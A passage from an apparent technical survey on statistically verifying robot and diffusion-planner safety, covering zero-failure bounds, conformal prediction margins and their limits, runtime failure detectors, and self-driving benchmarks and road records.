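Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of situations, and a test draws n situations independently. The chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

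| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the arm test by Giaretta and colleagues, DiRecT was safe in all 100 trials, clearly better than the 88 safe trials with guidance. Its true collision rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or about one trial in 34. One collision in the 100 trials would have raised that upper limit only to 4.7 percent. On the real arm that Huang and colleagues used, a perfect result in a scene meant five safe trials out of five, so the true collision rate in that scene could be as high as 45 percent.

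Verifying a low failure rate requires very long tests. For example, showing that a robot fails less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At one minute each, that is nearly six years of continuous operation.

The formula also assumes independent trials from the population of interest. A hundred runs in one scene sample the noise 100 times but the scene only once. Diffusion planners tend to produce candidates that nearly all fail on some problems and almost never fail on others, so ten runs in each of ten scenes may provide little more information about new scenes than one run in each.

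A perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability when many planners are tested. A planner that fails 3 percent of the time has a 4.8 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If 20 such planners are tested, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 62 percent.

### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Counting collisions uses only one bit of information from each run. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the early 2000s, uses the size of the errors to choose a safety margin. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 95 percent, it works as follows:

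1. Engineers run the robot 99 times, in situations drawn from the population in which it will work.
2. For each run, they record the largest distance between the planned and the actual position at any moment.
3. They sort the 99 distances and take the 95th smallest as the margin.
4. In a new situation, the planner accepts only plans that clear every obstacle by at least this margin.

The third step works because, if the new run comes from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5 percent. So if the margin is 4 cm and the plan stays at least 4 cm from everything, the robot has at least a 95 percent chance of avoiding a collision, provided the map is accurate.

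The argument requires only that the 100 runs be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. It holds however the planner works and whatever distribution the errors follow. Because each run contributes its largest error, the margin covers the whole motion at once.

With n runs and an allowed failure probability α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A 95 percent guarantee therefore needs at least 19 runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task to calibrate its monitor, so the threshold was the largest of the 19 scores. A 99.9 percent guarantee needs at least 999 runs. Rare failures remain hard to bound with conformal prediction, because a one-in-a-million guarantee needs about a million runs.

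The 95 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 99 runs may contain too few large errors and give too small a margin. In about one set out of 20, the margin covers less than 91 percent of new runs.

### Average problems and hard ones

Suppose 90 percent of a robot's problems are in open rooms and 10 percent are in clutter. A margin that covers 99 percent of the errors in open rooms and 59 percent of those in clutter reaches the 95 percent target:

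0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

In clutter, where a collision is most likely, the error exceeds the margin in two out of five runs. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the average over all problems. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) states that its guarantee doesn't apply to each task separately. Engineers can calibrate open rooms and clutter separately if they can tell them apart beforehand, but each group then needs its own calibration runs, and the guarantee still covers only the average within each group.

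Choosing among many plans can also break the guarantee. Suppose a planner compares 100 candidates, and the error in the predicted motion exceeds the margin for five of them. The candidate that looks fastest may well be one of those five, because a prediction that wrongly cuts a corner makes a plan look faster than it is. The chosen plan is then not typical of the plans engineers used to calibrate the margin.

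Natraj and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on the worst case. For each calibration problem, they consider every sequence of commands that solves the problem according to an approximate model of the robot. The problem's score is the largest deviation between the model and the real robot across these sequences. The resulting margin covers whichever plan the planner picks. In practice, they use a finite selection of sequences because nobody can run them all on a robot, and this makes the guarantee approximate.

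### When people react to the robot

Forecasts of people's movements also need margins, but the robot's own behaviour can invalidate the calibration. Suppose a robot stands at the side of a corridor while its cameras record 99 people walking past, and the 95th smallest forecast error is 40 cm. The robot then drives down the corridor, staying at least 40 cm away from every forecast position. People now step aside or stop to let it pass, which nobody did in the recordings, so the errors can be much larger than 40 cm.

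Collecting new recordings with the robot in motion solves only part of the problem. The new margin they produce changes how the robot drives, and people react to that change as well.

Many conformal planners assume that such reactions do not occur. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), an early method for robots among moving agents, covers only non-interactive planning. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) assumes that the robot's motion has no effect on the obstacles, which keeps the calibration valid. This assumption is reasonable for a small robot waiting to cross a busy road, but much less reasonable for one pushing through a crowd.

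Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, so a margin calibrated on a quiet afternoon may be too small at rush hour. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model to generate calibration data for conditions the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They enlarge the margin to allow for differences, up to a fixed limit, between the generated data and reality. In simulated crowds, a conformal planner without these changes had more safety violations when conditions shifted. The guarantee holds only if the true difference stays within the limit, which engineers have to choose without knowing exactly what conditions the robot will meet.

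### Conformal prediction with diffusion planners

*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a planner built on Diffuser. During training, the method adds a high quantile of the model's errors to the loss to push the model to reduce its larger errors. In three simulated mazes, the planner's average score was 125.3, compared with 119.5 for Diffuser.

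After training, Sun and colleagues calibrate the reward that the planner's trajectories earn, which gives a range that should contain the reward of a new run with a chosen probability. In a maze that rewards reaching the goal, this range describes how well the robot is likely to do, but a high reward doesn't rule out contact with a wall. A safety guarantee would require calibrating clearance or position errors.

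The planner in *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) parks simulated vehicles using images from above. It has no learned denoiser and, like the model-based diffusion methods described earlier, improves a command sequence by averaging random variations of it. A network predicts the vehicle's motion from the images and commands. Kim and colleagues calibrated the position and heading errors of these predictions on 1,000 recorded runs, with a target of 95 percent, which gives a band of possible positions around each predicted motion. The planner keeps a command sequence only as far as the whole band stays clear of obstacles and the vehicle can still stop safely.

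In 288 trials, the vehicles never collided, left the permitted area or jackknifed. By the zero-failure formula, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0 percent for the three test settings together and 3.1 percent for each one separately, since each had 96 trials. The hardest setting was a truck with a trailer:

| Version, truck with trailer | Successful parking |
|---|---|
| No safety check | 60.4% |
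| Safety check on the predicted motion only | 72.9% |
| Safety check on the whole band | 82.3% |

Without any safety check, 34.4 percent of the trailer runs were unsafe. At least in simulation, adding the band made the planner both more cautious and more successful, probably because an unsafe run can't count as a success.

The theorem behind the method covers only one plan that the vehicle follows to the end, which takes about five seconds for the trailer. In the tests, however, the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds, and one successful manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans. If each plan may fail with a probability of 5 percent, the probabilities add up to more than 1, which gives no useful bound for the whole manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues also note that the coverage guarantee doesn't hold for all candidates at once and excludes errors in the obstacle map, which another network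 produces from the image.

Wider margins can be a greater drawback when obstacles move. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) tested a conventional planner on a robot that balances on a ball. When the planner assumed obstacles would keep moving at constant velocity, the robot collided in 7 of 30 simulated runs. With a conformal margin around the forecasts, it collided in none, but its median closest approach to an obstacle was 28 cm, compared with 13 cm for a planner that knew the obstacles' future positions. In a narrow corridor, the extra 15 cm could prevent the robot from getting through.

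### Checking a plan by damaging it

A robot could also try to detect when a particular plan or situation is about to lead to failure. Such a detector misses a failure if it doesn't flag a run that goes wrong, and raises a false alarm if it interrupts a run that would have succeeded.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, use the diffusion model to check its own plans. They add noise to a finished plan x, let the model remove the noise, and measure how far the restored plan is from the original. The average distance over several noise samples is the restoration gap:

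gap(x) = E ‖x − restore(x + σ·ε)‖

Here σ sets the amount of noise and ε is standard Gaussian noise. Denoising moves a noisy plan toward plans that resemble the training data. A plan that already resembles the training data changes little, while a plan that goes through a wall tends to become a path around it, far from the original plan.

The amount of noise must be chosen carefully, because too much can make good and bad paths indistinguishable by their gaps. Suppose good paths pass a post at an offset of +0.5 or −0.5, and a bad path goes through the middle at 0. With moderate noise, a good path returns to its own side, so the gap between its original and restored offsets is close to zero, while the bad path's gap is 0.5. With enough noise to erase which side the good path started on, it returns to each side half the time, so its average gap is also 0.5.

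Lee and colleagues found that strong noise (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) worked well in their tests. In a large simulated maze, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps than normal plans. They compared the gaps using histograms, without measuring the rates of misses and false alarms.

They also prove that both error rates are small if the score, the gradient of the network's learned log-density, is small in magnitude for every feasible plan and larger by a fixed margin for every infeasible one. This margin grows with the square root of the number of coordinates in the plan. Engineers would need to know the score of every infeasible plan to confirm that the condition holds, so the theorem explains why the method can work but doesn't provide an error rate for a particular robot.

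The gap can also help improve plans. Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict it and used the network's gradient as guidance. In the large maze, this raised the average score from 123.5 to 135.4. Adding a term that keeps the guidance from following errors in the predictor raised it to 143.9.

Like the other learned checks described earlier, the restoration gap can miss an obstacle that appears only at test time. If a new box blocks a familiar route, a plan that goes through the box still resembles the training data. The model restores the plan almost unchanged, so the gap stays small.

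### Watching a policy at work

Later detectors monitor a policy while the robot is moving. They target policies that work from camera images, for which there may be no map to check against.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the images are by comparing the outputs of two networks. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second has been trained to copy the first's outputs on images from successful runs. Their outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

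The other signal measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do. FIPER samples a batch of action sequences and estimates their entropy, which is low when the samples form a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading because it is high when half the samples pass a post on the left and half on the right, even if every sample is a good plan.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period. Researchers set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and needed no examples of failure. The tasks included stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the task, whether or not it hit anything.

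*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, which detects unfamiliar situations by comparing two copies of a flow-matching policy trained on the same data in different orders. The copies should learn similar velocities where data are plentiful but may differ where data are sparse, so the method raises an alarm when they disagree strongly. In the real-robot tests, it added 89 milliseconds to each decision, about half the time the policy needs on its own.

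| Detector | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, more sensitive threshold | 9% | 35% |
| FIPER, conformal threshold | 28% | 16% |
| FIPER, alarm on either signal | 7% | 57% |
| Disagreement between two copies | about 37% | 19% |

The last row comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show that the newer method is worse. In the newer method's tests, two older detectors had false-alarm rates of 42 and 46 percent. One of them was FIPER's familiarity signal used alone, which often reacted to new background objects that the policy could handle.

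FIPER's conformal threshold guarantees a maximum false alarm rate, which the researchers set at values between 1 and 10 percent, but the measured rate was 16 percent. This is probably because the guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, while the tests also included successful runs with changed objects or positions. STAC, an earlier detector that looks for inconsistencies between successive action sequences, has the same limit. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), its bound on false alarms requires the calibration and test runs to be independent draws from the same distribution.

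None of these guarantees limits the number of missed failures. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every failure. Bounding the misses would require examples of failures, which are dangerous to collect and may not resemble future ones.

False alarms matter most for robots that rarely fail. Suppose a policy fails in 1 percent of its runs and FIPER uses the more sensitive threshold. In 10,000 runs, it would raise an alarm in 91 of the 100 failures and in 3,465 of the 9,900 successes. Only one alarm in 39 would be real, and the robot's supervisors would probably start to ignore them. With the conformal threshold, one alarm in 23 would be real.

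An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. On average, FIPER detected failures after 30 percent of the maximum task length with the more sensitive threshold and after 47 percent with the conformal threshold. For a task with a one-minute limit, that is 18 or 28 seconds. This may be soon enough to recover a rope-folding task, but avoiding a collision can require a reaction within a fraction of a second.

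### Uncertainty fast enough for control

A controller can use uncertainty continuously by keeping a larger distance wherever a forecast is less certain. Sampling many forecasts to measure their spread is often too slow for this, so Xue and colleagues developed SCOPE, which estimates the spread around a forecast without repeated sampling.

The method estimates uncertainty from the shape of the learned distribution around that forecast. If a person's sideways position y follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the log-density is −y²/(2s²) plus a constant, and its second derivative is −1/s². A more sharply curved peak therefore means less uncertainty. SCOPE trains a small network to estimate this curvature for a whole trajectory, so that the planner doesn't have to compute it while the robot moves. This gives a tube around the forecast that is wide where nearby paths are almost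 equally likely. Clearly different routes, such as turning left or right, get separate forecasts, each with its own probability and tube. Xue and colleagues then rescale the tubes using held-out data.

The small network and the rescaling take 0.68 milliseconds, and the whole forecast takes 12.87. In a simulated corridor junction, a robot had to reach its goal among pedestrians:

| Pedestrians | Spread of 256 sampled forecasts | SCOPE |
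|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 100% |
| 6 | 90% | 96% |
| 9 | 83% | 93% |
| 12 | 87% | 92% |

The sampled forecasts did worse partly because they took up to seven times as long, so the robot acted on older information. Without rescaling, SCOPE's success rate with nine pedestrians fell from 93 to 86 percent.

In tests with a real robot arm working next to a person, the arm collided with the person in 3 of 30 trials using SCOPE and in 8 of 30 using a method with 64 sampled forecasts. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. Three collisions in 30 trials would also be far too many for a robot that works near people every day.

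SCOPE sets clearances rather than raising alarms, so it has no false-alarm or miss rate to compare with the detectors'. It also measures only the uncertainty that the diffusion model has learned. If every pedestrian in the training data walked straight ahead, the tube will be narrow even when a child is about to run after a ball. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data can make the tubes inaccurate. Comparing two copies of a model is meant to detect gaps in the data, so the two kinds of estimate could complement each other.

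### Driving scores and road records

The largest public tests are for self-driving cars, but their main results are usually scores rather than failure rates. In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, a run scores zero if the car causes a collision with another vehicle or a person, or leaves the road. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, comfort, speed and how close the car came to a collision. Being hit from behind by another car while standing still doesn't count as a failure.

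An average score gives only an upper limit on how often the car fails. If failed runs score 0 and no run scores more than 1, the share of failures is at most one minus the average. An average of 0.9, for example, could mean a failure rate anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. A planner that drives smoothly but sometimes crashes can have the same average as one that never crashes but drives slowly. *PC-Diffuser*'s higher average on nuPlan's standard set therefore doesn't show by itself that the car crashed less often.

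In the original form of NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, the planner makes one plan from recorded sensor data, and the program scores the next four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This makes testing fast, but the score can't account for errors that build up over many plans, or for a driver who brakes because the planner's car has cut in. A high NAVSIM score is therefore evidence of good individual plans, but it doesn't show how safely the car would drive for an hour.

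Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has the best-documented record on real roads. In the company's published analyses of tens of millions of driverless miles, its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This record is much stronger evidence than any simulator result because it includes real sensors, real weather and people who react to the cars.

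Bounding the rate of the rarest failures takes even longer driving records. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate.

An injury count also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to injure no one, such as passing a stopped school bus. In 2025, US regulators opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's cars had done this, and the company recalled its software to correct the problem.

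The low crash rate and the school bus incidents both reflect the whole system, including sensors, maps, forecasts, planning software, remote staff and the choice of where to drive. Neither isolates the effect of the planner, so neither can count for or against diffusion planning.
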